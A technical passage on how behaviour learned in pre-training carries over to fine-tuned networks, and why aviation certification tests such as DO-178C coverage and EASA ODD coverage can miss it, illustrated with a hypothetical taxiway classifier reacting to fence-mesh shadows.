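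This is the same kind of residual behaviour as the reaction to mesh. The target data did not contain the pattern, and the adapted network reacted to it while the control did not. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned from web text that the word often appears as an insult. Fine-tuning then taught the classifier to flag insults, so both stages of training probably contributed.

Other work found that changes to the source model can carry over more generally. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that first trains a language model to be less biased on one task, then replaces its output layer and fine-tunes it on another without further correction. The results were favourable in experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronoun interpretation. The effects may have lasted better than those of the debiasing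 algorithm that Steed and colleagues used because this method retrains the model on a whole task, while the algorithm adjusts only word representations.

*Bias after Prompting* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed an apparent lack of bias transfer to mismatched measures and noisy datasets. A source model's preference for "she" in a sentence about nurses measures something different from an occupation classifier's error rate, so a weak correlation between the two does not rule out inheritance.

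### How much target data is enough?

In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments on faces, a few thousand target pictures were enough to remove the inherited gender bias, but that isn't a general rule. In another experiment, they pre-trained networks on gender and fine-tuned them to recognise objects in everyday scenes, which they chose so that the objects strongly predicted a person's gender. The difference between these networks and the controls grew when they increased the target data from 1,000 pictures to 10,000. They suspect that the additional pictures reinforced gender because it was such a useful cue in this dataset.

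The content of the target pictures can matter more than their number. In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks on only 128 pictures of household objects and tested them on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes across a wide range of countries and incomes. When 10% of the target pictures came from Dollar Street, a network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, against 13.1% for one pre-trained on more geographically varied pictures. Raising the share to 20%, or about 13 more Dollar Street pictures, increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. The source model's weakness here was a missing ability rather than residual behaviour.

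### Comparisons between source models

A study can estimate how strongly the choice of source model affects the result if it compares enough models. Ramos and colleagues compared only ten CLIP models, and a test with that sample size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 about one time in five.

Their work also shows that an overall bias score may not predict how a model reacts to a particular kind of picture. Among 29 CLIP models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias across the whole dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures containing guitars.

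Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a stronger influence from the source model. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, with three random seeds for each combination. Networks from the same source model had more similar biases than networks trained on the same instructions.

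The grouping was loose, though. Itzhak and colleagues measured it with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the networks by source model, 0.028 by instructions and 0.014 at random. Networks from different source models were on average only about 12% farther apart than networks from the same one.

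An engineer who tested only the source models' answers would also have had little warning of the later biases. On one test of whether a believable conclusion distorts a judgement of logic, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, where zero means no bias. After each model's original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most of the networks kept the direction of bias associated with their source model.

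Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and so makes inheritance more likely, but they found the same grouping in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pre-training data, so the experiment shows the influence of the source model as a whole rather than of its pre-training data alone.

### Errors that adapted networks share

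Networks adapted from the same source model tend to make some of the same mistakes, as Neyshabur and colleagues found for image classifiers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern when developers fine-tune one foundation model on different text datasets, particularly if the datasets are alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 349 models on 12,032 questions each. When two models were both wrong, they were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same base architecture, and 6.6 points more likely if they had the same developer. These figures don't isolate the effect of inheritance, because one developer's models may also share training data and methods.

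Shared errors make a failure more serious for anyone who relies on several networks to check one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the basic inequality. Let $q_B$ be the probability that a network adapted from source model $B$ gets a particular input wrong. If $k$ networks share a source model and are otherwise independent, the probability that all of them fail is the average of $q_B^k$ over possible source models. With a separate source model for each network, it is the $k$-th power of the average. The first quantity is never smaller:

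$$\mathbb{E}_B[q_B^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}_B[q_B])^k$$

Suppose networks fine-tuned from one source model in ten misread a mesh shadow 90% of the time, and networks fine-tuned from the other nine misread it 1% of the time. The average error rate is 9.9%. Three networks with separately chosen source models would all misread the shadow about 0.1% of the time, but three with the same source model would all misread it about 7.3% of the time. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same source model would not generally remove the shared weakness.

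A hundred classifiers adapted from the same popular pretrained network may all have the same fault, so they provide much less information for estimating the network rate than a hundred classifiers with different origins.

### Why do the findings disagree?

The experiments differ in which weights the researchers trained, how much target data they used, and whether the relevant pattern occurred in that data.

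| Experiment | Weights trained | Pattern in target data? | Influence of source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from biographies | All | Yes, through related words | Very small |
| Toxic comments | All | Yes | Small |
| Toxic comments, identity terms removed | All | No | Large |
| Facial attributes, 1,024 pictures | All | Yes | Clear for 4 of 11 |
| Eyebags, about 4,096 pictures | All | Yes | No clear difference |
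| Captions and answers using CLIP | Connecting network only | Yes | No reliable correlation |
| Mesh pasted on CIFAR-10 | Last layer only, or all | No | Strong bias towards one class |

Wang and Russakovsky attributed their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, but freezing explains only part of the difference between studies' findings. Ramos and colleagues froze their source models completely and found no reliable relationship. Steed and colleagues trained the whole network and still found a large influence after removing the identity terms.

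The amount of target data also doesn't fully explain the results. The identity terms were fairly rare, so removing the comments that contained them must have left most of the roughly 130,000 comments. That is far more examples than Wang and Russakovsky needed to overwrite the bias in eyebags, but none of the remaining comments contained the terms.

The best explanation for these results is whether the pattern occurs in the target data. If it does, fine-tuning can correct the network's response, and enough balanced examples often will, but if the pattern is absent, no example directly penalises the response. In at least one exception, Salman and colleagues found that gender bias persisted after fine-tuning on balanced faces. The seven experiments in the table also differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

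The choice of research topics may have made the disagreement look larger. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes bias transfer as studied mainly in language models, with Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision. Wang and Russakovsky have also studied it in computer vision. Much of the language research concerns gender, ethnicity and religion, which ordinary target text mentions often. A finding that target data outweighs pre-training for these subjects may not apply to things that target data rarely includes, such as mesh on a taxiway.

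### Why failures in service would be hard to trace

All this evidence comes from researchers' own experiments. None of these studies traces a failure in service back to a pre-trained feature. Failures with this cause would be hard to identify even if they were common.

Suppose the taxiway classifier mistakes a fence shadow for a vehicle. The pilot sees that the taxiway is clear and continues, and perhaps nobody reports the error. If somebody does, the report will probably describe a false vehicle alarm in low sun. The manufacturer would naturally add pictures of fence shadows to the training data and fine-tune the network again. If the alarms stop, the manufacturer has little commercial reason to find out whether the error came from ImageNet or from the baggage trailers in the original target data.

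To trace the wrong label to residual behaviour, an investigator would need the original picture, the exact weights in use that day, the source model and the fine-tuning recipe. The investigator could then hold the mesh detector at its average value and run the picture again to see whether the detector had caused the wrong label. Showing that the detector came from pre-training would also require control models, which the manufacturer has too little data to train well. If the source model's supplier keeps its training data secret, the investigator may not think to look for mesh.

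A lack of recorded cases would therefore be weak evidence that the input rate is low.

### A study that could measure a rate

To estimate the feature rate, researchers would first need a list of the source model's features, compiled without regard to their likely effects. A sparse autoencoder could produce such a list. Researchers might then draw 40 features at random from each of five source models, 200 in total, and decide in advance which would serve a requirement of each target task.

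For every feature, researchers would make a realistic pattern that excites it and confirm the response in the source model. For some features, no one could produce such a pattern. These should stay in the total as untested, because dropping them could distort the result. If 12 features in a sample of 200 caused residual behaviour and 50 were untested, the rate in the sample could be from 6%, if none of the untested features caused it, to 31%, if all of them did.

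The researchers would then adapt each source model to, say, three target tasks, using both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, with five runs of each. This would produce 150 adapted networks, plus 15 controls trained from scratch. That is feasible for small networks, since Salman and colleagues could train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet in about an hour on a single graphics processor. The target datasets should be large enough to train competent controls, even if the researchers adapt the source models on only part of the data and repeat the comparison with different amounts.

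Researchers would also need to set a minimum effect size. For example, a feature might count if its pattern changes the average probability of any class by at least five percentage points more in the adapted networks than in the controls, for at least one task and method. A significance test alone would be a poor criterion because, at the usual 5% level, about 10 of 200 features would pass by chance even if nothing were inherited, and 12 or more would pass about three times in ten. Testing some meaningless patterns in the same way would show how many false positives the chosen threshold allows.

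Suppose all 200 features are testable, false positives are negligible, and 12 features pass. The estimated rate is $\hat p = 12/200 = 6\%$. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. If we tested 800 features and found the same proportion, the interval would narrow to between 4.6% and 7.9%. If none of the 200 features had passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15 features in a layer of 1,000.

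This interval assumes that the features are independent and covers only the uncertainty from sampling them. If all 12 came from one source model, that model's rate would be 12 of 40, or 30%, and the other four would have none. The overall rate of 6% would then describe none of the five models well, so the researchers should report each model's rate separately. Five source models would also be too few to draw strong conclusions about all the models that developers download.

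To measure the input rate, the researchers would need a different sample, made up of pictures from ordinary operation with nothing pasted into them. They could suppress each suspect feature in turn and count how often the label changed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent pictures with no label changes. At one picture a second, that is the taxiing time of 250 flights. But consecutive pictures from the same taxiway are nearly identical, so they would need many more flights.

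## Why can requirements-based tests pass while the behaviour remains?

A requirements-based test checks what a network does with inputs that somebody thought to specify. Residual behaviour can appear on other inputs, so a network can pass every such test and still have it. The same is true of conventional software, but engineers also measure how much of a conventional program the tests ran, a second check that a neural network passes almost automatically.

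### How engineers find unintended function in conventional software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Engineers write requirements, write code to meet them, and keep records that link each requirement to its code and its tests. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that the standard calls for two kinds of coverage. Engineers confirm that every requirement has tests, and they measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the source code those tests exercised.

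Structural coverage requirements become stricter from level D to level A. Level D has no structural coverage objective. Level C requires every statement to run at least once. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Suppose a program switches the taxiway classifier off if the aircraft is faster than 30 knots or visibility is below 800 metres. A test at 35 knots in clear air runs the switch-off statement, and adding a test with both values in range covers both outcomes of the decision. MC/DC also needs a test in which only the visibility is out of range.

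Now suppose the manufacturer had written a conventional program instead of training a network, and had reused code from a car-park system. The old code contains a routine that raises an alarm when it finds a fence. No aircraft requirement mentions fences, so no test calls the routine, and the coverage report lists its lines as never run. DO-178C then expects the engineers to find out why, and what they do next depends on the explanation:

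| Why the tests did not run the code | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| The tests missed part of a requirement | Add tests |
| The program needs the function, but nobody wrote the requirement | Write the requirement and test it |
| The code traces to no requirement (extraneous code) | Remove it and assess which tests to repeat |
| The code traces to a requirement, but the designers do not intend it to run in this configuration (deactivated code) | Show that it cannot run by accident, and test it in any configuration that uses it |

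Dead code is extraneous code that cannot run in any operational configuration. Another kind of extraneous code is legacy code that a team kept by mistake after dropping its requirements, such as the fence routine, which the engineers would delete.

This works because the unwanted function has its own lines of code. Tests without fences never run the fence routine's lines, and deleting those lines removes the function. Structural coverage is much weaker against an unwanted term in a formula that the program evaluates every time, because the tests run that line whether or not the term belongs there. The same weakness applies to a neural network, which is in effect one very long formula.

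### Where a network keeps its functions

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, describe the difference in terms of what determines behaviour, which is mainly instructions in classical software and mainly data in machine learning. The instructions for a simple layer fit into a few lines:

```
for each unit j:
    sum = bias[j]
    for each input i:
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * input[i]
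    if sum < 0:
        sum = 0
    output[j] = sum
```

The taxiway classifier's mesh detector is a row of numbers in `weight`. It has no lines of code to itself, and the program uses its numbers on every picture, with or without mesh. Engineers therefore cannot find the detector by looking for lines that the tests skipped. The closest category for it is extraneous code. It is not dead code, because the program uses it, and it is not deactivated code, because it traces to no requirement and nothing prevents it from running.

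DO-178C has a process for data that changes what software does, such as configuration tables. Dmitriev and colleagues considered using it for a network's weights but rejected it because engineers would have to verify all the behaviour the weights produce. They judge this practical for a small table and impossible for a large network. Instead, they propose treating the trained network as a set of detailed, low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. This is workable at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. At higher levels, engineers would need to show that their tests cover the requirements contained in the network, but nobody can read those requirements from the weights.

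### Can a single picture give full coverage?

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer state in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% structural coverage of a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier report in which one randomly picked input covered all of the code. Neither paper measures this, but the reader can check it using the lines above.

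Processing one picture runs every line. The `if` statement must also come out both true and false, which happens as long as one unit in the layer has a negative sum and another has a positive one. With hundreds of units, this is practically certain. The decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC adds no further requirement. The claim is therefore correct for this code under all three measures, although conventional code around the network, such as a routine for handling a missing camera image, still needs its own tests. The same picture would still give 100% coverage if an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers.

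Bezzecchi and colleagues give a less exact reason, which is that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The program computes every unit for every picture, but many units then output zero. If a unit counted as covered only when its output rose above zero, one picture would rarely be enough to cover them all. Coverage also depends on how the program is written. If a tool gave each unit its own `if` statement, a single picture could produce only one of the two outcomes at each, and decision coverage of those statements would be 50%.

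Researchers have proposed measures, usually called neuron coverage, that count the units active during testing. These could catch some residual behaviour. In the backdoored road-sign network that Gu and colleagues built, certain units were active only when the yellow square was present. Ordinary tests would not have activated those units, so they would have appeared on a list of inactive units. A mesh detector with zero output on every taxiway picture would also appear on that list.

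But a mesh detector that responds faintly to baggage trailers is more worrying, and a single trailer picture would take it off the list. Raising the threshold for "active" would help only if engineers knew how strong a response to expect. A feature can also be a direction across many units, and ordinary pictures may activate each of those units separately without ever producing the combination. Engineers can't test every combination, because 100 units that are each either on or off have $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A unit that no test activated also has no comment to explain what it does. It might be left over from ImageNet, or it might detect a rare sign that the classifier is required to recognise.

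Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that structural coverage does not work for neural networks, because 100% coverage is too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues agree that developers must look for unintended function in another way.

### What do the taxiway tests cover?

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* bases completeness on coverage of the operating conditions rather than the code. Its objective LM-16 asks the applicant to confirm that it has finished verifying the trained model. The suggested evidence includes correct test procedures, an explanation for every discrepancy in the results, coverage of all the requirements, and a performance evaluation covering all pairs of operational design domain (ODD) parameters.

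Suppose the taxiway classifier's ODD has five parameters, and the manufacturer divides each into four levels:

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumination (thousand lux) | 2–10 | 10–30 | 30–60 | Over 60 |
| Visibility (km) | 0.8–1.5 | 1.5–3 | 3–8 | Over 8 |
| Ground | Dry | Damp | Wet | Standing water |
| Taxi speed (knots) | 0–8 | 8–15 | 15–22 | 22–30 |
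| Image blur | None | Slight | Moderate | At the limit |

Five parameters form ten pairs, and with four levels per parameter, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. This gives 160 pairs of values, such as "wet ground with slight blur". Each picture covers ten of them, and a well-chosen set of 16 pictures covers all 160 exactly once. Covering every combination of all five parameters would take 4⁵ = 1,024 pictures.

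The manufacturer is more thorough and tests 3,000 pictures, with at least one for each of the 1,024 combinations. The fence shadow at the smaller airport falls under one of these combinations: strong sun, visibility over 8 km, dry ground, 8 to 15 knots and no blur. The test set includes pictures of this combination from large airports, none with mesh, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The tests are complete by the measure in LM-16, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier has a mesh detector.

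Adding mesh as a sixth parameter, with the levels "absent" and "present", would add 40 pairs of values to cover, bringing the total to 200. Sixteen well-chosen pictures would still cover them all. The effort of extra testing is not the obstacle, because a single line about mesh in the ODD would have forced the manufacturer to consider it.

The company could add that line while meeting another EASA objective, DM-08, which requires it to reassess the ODD near the end of the work and confirm that the test data is complete and representative enough to cover it. An engineer who had taxied past a perimeter fence at sunrise might well think of adding the line then, but the test results wouldn't prompt the idea, because every test has passed.

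The term "unintended behaviour" can make the gap harder to notice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has described unintended behaviour as a model's output for inputs outside the ODD. All five ODD parameters are in range when the fence shadow falls on the taxiway, so a team that followed this usage would not look for unintended behaviour there.

Tests can also pass when mesh is present. If a picture shows a vehicle in a mesh shadow, the mesh detector pushes the output towards the correct answer. Only a picture with a mesh shadow and no vehicle could expose the fault.

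### What do 3,000 passes prove?

If a classifier mislabels a share $p$ of the pictures it meets, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.0010$$

With 3,000 passes and no failures, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to the kind of pictures the manufacturer sampled, and it does not rule out much rarer failures.

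Suppose mesh shadows appear in one operating picture in 100,000, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong. The chance that none of the 3,000 test pictures contains such a shadow is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{3000} \approx 0.970$$

so the fault would escape the tests about 97% of the time. This does not contradict the bound of 0.1%, since a failure rate of one in 100,000 is a hundred times lower.

The manufacturer calculated the bound correctly for large airports, but it may not hold at other airports. If one picture in 50 at the smaller airport shows a mesh shadow, and the classifier mislabels 90% of those, its failure rate there is 1.8%, or 18 times the limit.

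The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent. If the 3,000 pictures came from 100 taxi runs, with 30 nearly identical frames from each, they would provide little more evidence than 100 pictures. The bound would then be about 3%.

Requirements-based tests usually do not meet the assumptions. Engineers choose a foggy picture because a requirement mentions fog, rather than drawing pictures at random from a year's operation. This is a good way to examine the conditions that the requirements name, but it does not give a failure rate for ordinary operation and is not especially likely to reveal a pattern that nobody named.

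### Networks with equal scores

A test set can also fail to distinguish networks that will behave differently in service. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

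They trained groups of networks in the same way except for the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Within a group, the image classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, such as pictures with altered contrast or pixelation. The team found similar effects in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

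The linear classifier with an unused third weight is an extreme case, because no amount of testing on data without mesh could reveal that weight's value.

Suppose the taxiway engineers fine-tune the same source model ten times and every version passes all 3,000 tests. Four might read a mesh shadow as a vehicle, three might read it as a sign, and three might ignore it. The test results would give the engineers no reason to prefer the last three. If they picked the version with the highest confidence on the test pictures, they might choose the one that made the most use of the faint response to baggage trailers.

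### Could a requirement forbid the behaviour?

The false alarm caused by the fence shadow can look like the result of careless specification. A sensible manufacturer would surely write a requirement such as "the classifier shall not report a vehicle when the taxiway is clear". The false alarm breaks this requirement, so requirements can cover the behaviour.

This objection is fair, and such a requirement is worth having because it establishes that the output is a fault once somebody has a picture of the shadow. But it specifies the wrong output without specifying the input that produces it. The manufacturer would test it with pictures of clear taxiways, and the 3,000 test pictures already include many of those. A broader requirement could forbid the output to change because of anything other than signs and vehicles. That would cover mesh along with everything else, so the tester would still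 have to decide what to vary.

EASA also asks for tests beyond normal conditions. These cover stability against disturbances such as sensor noise, and robustness in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. They also include out-of-distribution cases, which are inputs unlike the training data, and "adversarial" cases, which EASA describes as not based on the requirements. A company that followed this guidance well would test many pictures that no requirement mentions, and one of them might contain a fence.

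Out-of-distribution tests come closest to covering mesh, because the fence shadow is unlike anything in the training pictures, but someone still has to choose which unfamiliar things to show the network. The other methods do not target patterns like mesh. A stability test might change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A shadow can take a patch of concrete from 180 to 90, far outside that range, and it does so in a regular pattern across the picture. EASA notes that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within limits, seem for now to work only for local evaluations. An adversarial search tries to find a change that flips the label, but that change may look like faint noise and not show how the network responds to fences.

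Cofer separates stability and robustness from generalisation, which he defines as the response to new inputs that lie inside the ODD but between the training examples. The fence shadow falls mostly under generalisation. For a network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range, he suggests that engineers could use formal proof or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that it has no unintended function. He explicitly excludes images from this suggestion. For low-criticality systems, he says that black-box testing against requirements does not address unintended function.

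### Generating test pictures from requirements

Image generators can produce far more test pictures than a company could photograph. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn requirements directly into tests. Each requirement has a condition and a permitted result. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, a driving network shall not accelerate.

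Researchers collected the training pictures that met a requirement's condition and fine-tuned a text-to-image model called Flux on them. They used it to generate new pictures intended to meet the same condition, and a program checked whether the tested network's output for each picture was permitted. They generated 1,000 pictures per requirement and repeated the process ten times. Across handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving, the networks failed tests for 17 of 19 requirements, even though they did well on ordinary measures.

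Some failures were caused by faulty tests. Mozumder and colleagues inspected samples from the worst cases and estimated that false failures, in which the picture did not meet the requirement's condition, made up less than 11.5% of all tests for any requirement, including tests that passed. For a requirement to accelerate at a green light with no vehicle within 10 metres, all 30 failures they inspected were false because each picture showed a vehicle too close in front. After they changed the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed.

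Other failures pointed to a problem with the requirement itself. The driving network often did not slow down for a red light, but in the failures the researchers inspected, the light was a long way down the road. They suggest that a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres.

These tests do vary features that the requirements leave out, but only as a by-product. When a network failed to detect glasses on people, comparing the failed and passed pictures suggested that gender might play a part, though no requirement mentioned gender. In another test, ImageNet classifiers sometimes labelled pictures of insects as daisies or cardoons because the generator had drawn the insect on a large flower.

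But gender and flowers were already common in the training pictures. Mozumder and colleagues wanted the generated pictures to have the same mix of features as the training data, because unrealistic pictures can cause misleading failures. They largely succeeded. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix, the pictures for the vehicle-in-front requirement scored 0.043, compared with 0.071 for Flux without fine-tuning. They calculated this score only for features on a prepared list, so it would not show whether an unlisted pattern was missing. A generator fine-tuned on 6,000 taxiway pictures without mesh would rarely produce any mesh, and the better it matched those pictures, the less likely it would be to expose the mesh detector.

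### Varying what the requirements leave out

A later method makes the unnamed features its main subject. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, start from a picture $x$ on which the network $N$ already meets a requirement. They change one feature $f$ that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, to get an edited picture $\Delta(x,f)$. If $\phi_y$ stands for "the output is permitted", and the edited picture still meets the requirement's condition, the network passes when

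$$\phi_y(N(x)) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))$$

An expert first lists features that should be irrelevant in a tree, for example "vehicle in front", then "colour", then "green". The tree can have open slots for features the expert did not think of. For each feature, an image-editing model edits each of 100 pictures ten times, which gives 1,000 tests per feature. A vision-language model then compares each edited picture that failed its test with the original and describes what changed. *SeFaR* groups similar descriptions, and the most common ones become the features to test in the next round. In the driving experiment, this process found that teal caused failures, although the expert's tree did not include it.

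Some changes that no driver would consider relevant had large effects:

| Change to the picture | What the network had to do | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in front becomes green | Not accelerate | 39.7% |
| Vehicle in front becomes blue | Not accelerate | 11.3% |
| Vehicle in front becomes a truck | Not accelerate | 10.5% |
| Different lighting | Not steer left from the leftmost lane | 29.1% |
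| Different traffic-light pole | Not steer left from the leftmost lane | 26.7% |
| Different lighting and pole | Not steer left from the leftmost lane | 51.3% |
| Different background | Not steer left from the leftmost lane | 90.3% |
| Dust storm | Find big rocks on Mars | 2.4% |

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. Mozumder and colleagues had set aside several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round produced no failures, so this figure is not a general failure rate. The background edits also changed many things at once. According to separate classifiers, about 93% of the edited pictures still met the requirement's condition, so faulty tests explain only a small part of the result.

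These experiments are unusually relevant to transfer learning because the driving network, which comes from *RBT4DNN*, is a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on pictures from a driving simulator. A reaction to green vehicles could have come from ImageNet, but it could equally have come from a shortage of green vehicles in the simulator or from small traces that the editing model left in the pictures. Mozumder and colleagues did not test a network trained only on the simulator pictures, so the results show that the driving network is sensitive to features absent from the requirements, but not where that sensitivity came from. Testing a simulator-only network on the same edited pictures would be a simple extension.

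Whether *SeFaR* would find the taxiway fault depends on the tree and on the editing model. If the expert listed "shadows" without specifying what kind, the editing model might draw the shadow of a chain-link fence. If 1% of its edits included one, 1,000 tests would almost certainly include several. If only one edit in 10,000 did, there would be about a 90% chance that 1,000 tests included none. These odds don't depend on how often mesh shadows occur at airports, which is an advantage when the pattern is rare in operation. But nobody can calculate them in advance, so passing every test would not rule out a reaction to mesh.

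### What does transfer learning add?

Requirements-based tests can also miss unwanted behaviour in a network trained from scratch. A single picture can execute all of its code, and its test pictures leave out the same fence shadows. D'Amour and colleagues produced networks with equal test scores but different behaviour without needing a source model.

Transfer learning changes which behaviours the tests are likely to miss. Training a network only on 6,000 pictures without mesh would not teach it to detect mesh selectively. It may still mislabel the shadow, but repeated training runs are less likely to produce the same wrong label. The adapted network starts with a detector learned from real fences in ImageNet, so it is more likely to have a consistent bias like the one Salman and colleagues found with mesh.

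Transfer learning also weakens the review of training data, which would otherwise make up for some of what the tests miss. The manufacturer's engineers can look through 6,000 taxiway pictures, notice the slatted trailers, and ask what the classifier might have learned from them. They can't thoroughly review a source dataset of a million pictures, and they can't review it at all if the supplier keeps the data secret.

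The benefits of pre-training make the problem easier to overlook. A network trained from scratch on 6,000 pictures might well fail the ordinary tests and never reach an aircraft. The adapted network passes because pre-training gave it good general features, along with the mesh detector. It may still make far fewer mistakes overall than the network trained from scratch, on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. But its good test results come from the features that the taxiway task uses, so they are no evidence about other features, such as the mesh detector.

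Transfer learning gives the engineers one advantage over training from scratch. If they know the source model was trained on ImageNet, they can read the dataset's list of 1,000 classes, find "chainlink fence" among them, and test for it.

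## How can residual behaviour be found and removed?

The taxiway engineers can start with the list of ImageNet classes and, with some controls, use it to search systematically for residual behaviour. They should search before they try to remove anything, because without a known trigger they cannot check whether the removal worked.

### A search that starts from the source model

Salman and colleagues set out to show that inheritance happens, so a few well-chosen patterns were enough. A manufacturer has a harder job. It wants to find as many inherited reactions as it can, and it also has to decide which of its findings to believe. A workable procedure has six steps:

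1. List the candidates. Go through the source classes and mark everything the camera could see in service, including things that merely look similar. For mesh, ImageNet offers window screens, spider webs and honeycombs as well as chain-link fences.
2. Draw each pattern as it would appear in service. For the taxiway that means a faint, slanted shadow on concrete as well as a fence in front of the camera.
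3. Add the pattern to ordinary photographs and check that the source model's score for the matching class goes up. If it doesn't, redraw the pattern before dropping it.
4. Add the pattern to target pictures of every class, and record how the outputs change in several adapted networks and several from-scratch controls.
5. Repeat step 4 with networks adapted from a second source model.
6. Correct for the number of patterns tried, then photograph the real thing for every pattern that still stands out.

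The candidate list should also include shortcuts that researchers have already found in similar networks. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-trained image networks relied too heavily on texture, or on an object's position or orientation. An engineer can test for these by repainting a vehicle with another texture or moving it to the edge of the frame. Backgrounds need testing too, since an ImageNet network that Bykov and colleagues examined gave high "Siberian husky" scores to snowy scenes.

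For step 4, let $\Delta_{f,c}$ be the average change in the probability of class $c$ when an engineer adds pattern $f$. The inherited part is roughly

$$D_{f,c} = \Delta_{f,c}^{\text{adapted}} - \Delta_{f,c}^{\text{control}}$$

Suppose mesh shadows on a clear taxiway raise the probability of "vehicle" by 22 percentage points in the adapted networks and by 4 in the controls. Then $D$ is 18 points. The other 4 points are the effect of a dark pattern on any network trained on these pictures.

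The second source model is there because the from-scratch controls may be too poor to trust. It provides a competent network with a different history, and the combination of results suggests where a reaction came from:

| Adapted from ImageNet | Adapted from second source | Trained from scratch | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reaction | Weak | Weak | The ImageNet source model |
| Strong reaction | Strong | Weak | Something both source models learned |
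| Strong reaction | Strong | Strong | The taxiway pictures, or the drawn pattern itself |
| Weak reaction | Weak | Strong | The taxiway pictures, with pre-training suppressing the effect |

If the source dataset is public and the network is small, the manufacturer can pre-train the second source model itself, without the fence class. Other photographs would still have fences in their backgrounds, so a weak reaction in the second set of networks is better evidence than a strong one.

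### How many patterns, and how many networks?

If the engineers test 60 patterns against all three output classes, they make 180 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about nine of these would appear significant by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.028%.

Five adapted networks and five controls can't meet that threshold on a test that uses only ranks, however large the effect. If pre-training made no difference, the labels "adapted" and "control" would be arbitrary. The chance that all five adapted networks would then rank above all five controls, or all below them, is

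$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.8\%$$

With eight runs of each, the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 12,870, or about 0.016%, which is low enough. A test that assumes bell-shaped variation between runs could give smaller p-values, but five runs are too few to check that assumption.

A threshold this strict makes sense for claiming that a reaction is inherited, but it is too strict for deciding what to photograph at an airport. A false lead wastes an afternoon, while a missed reaction could do much more harm. Most teams would probably want two thresholds, though the looser one matters more for safety.

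The procedure can still miss a lot. It covers only patterns that somebody listed, so it could overlook patterns such as text watermarks, which have no ImageNet class. It tests patterns one at a time, so it could miss a reaction that needs both mesh and low sun. A badly drawn pattern can also fail to activate a feature that a real fence would activate.

### When the pre-training data is secret

Without a class list, the engineers have to find out what the source model responds to. If the supplier kept the original output layer and named its outputs, the engineers can use those names as the list. If not, ImageNet's 1,000 classes make a reasonable generic list, because almost any large collection of photographs will contain fences, umbrellas and traffic lights. Step 3 then shows which of the patterns the source model has features for, although the engineers have to look for a change in the model's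 internal values instead of a class score.

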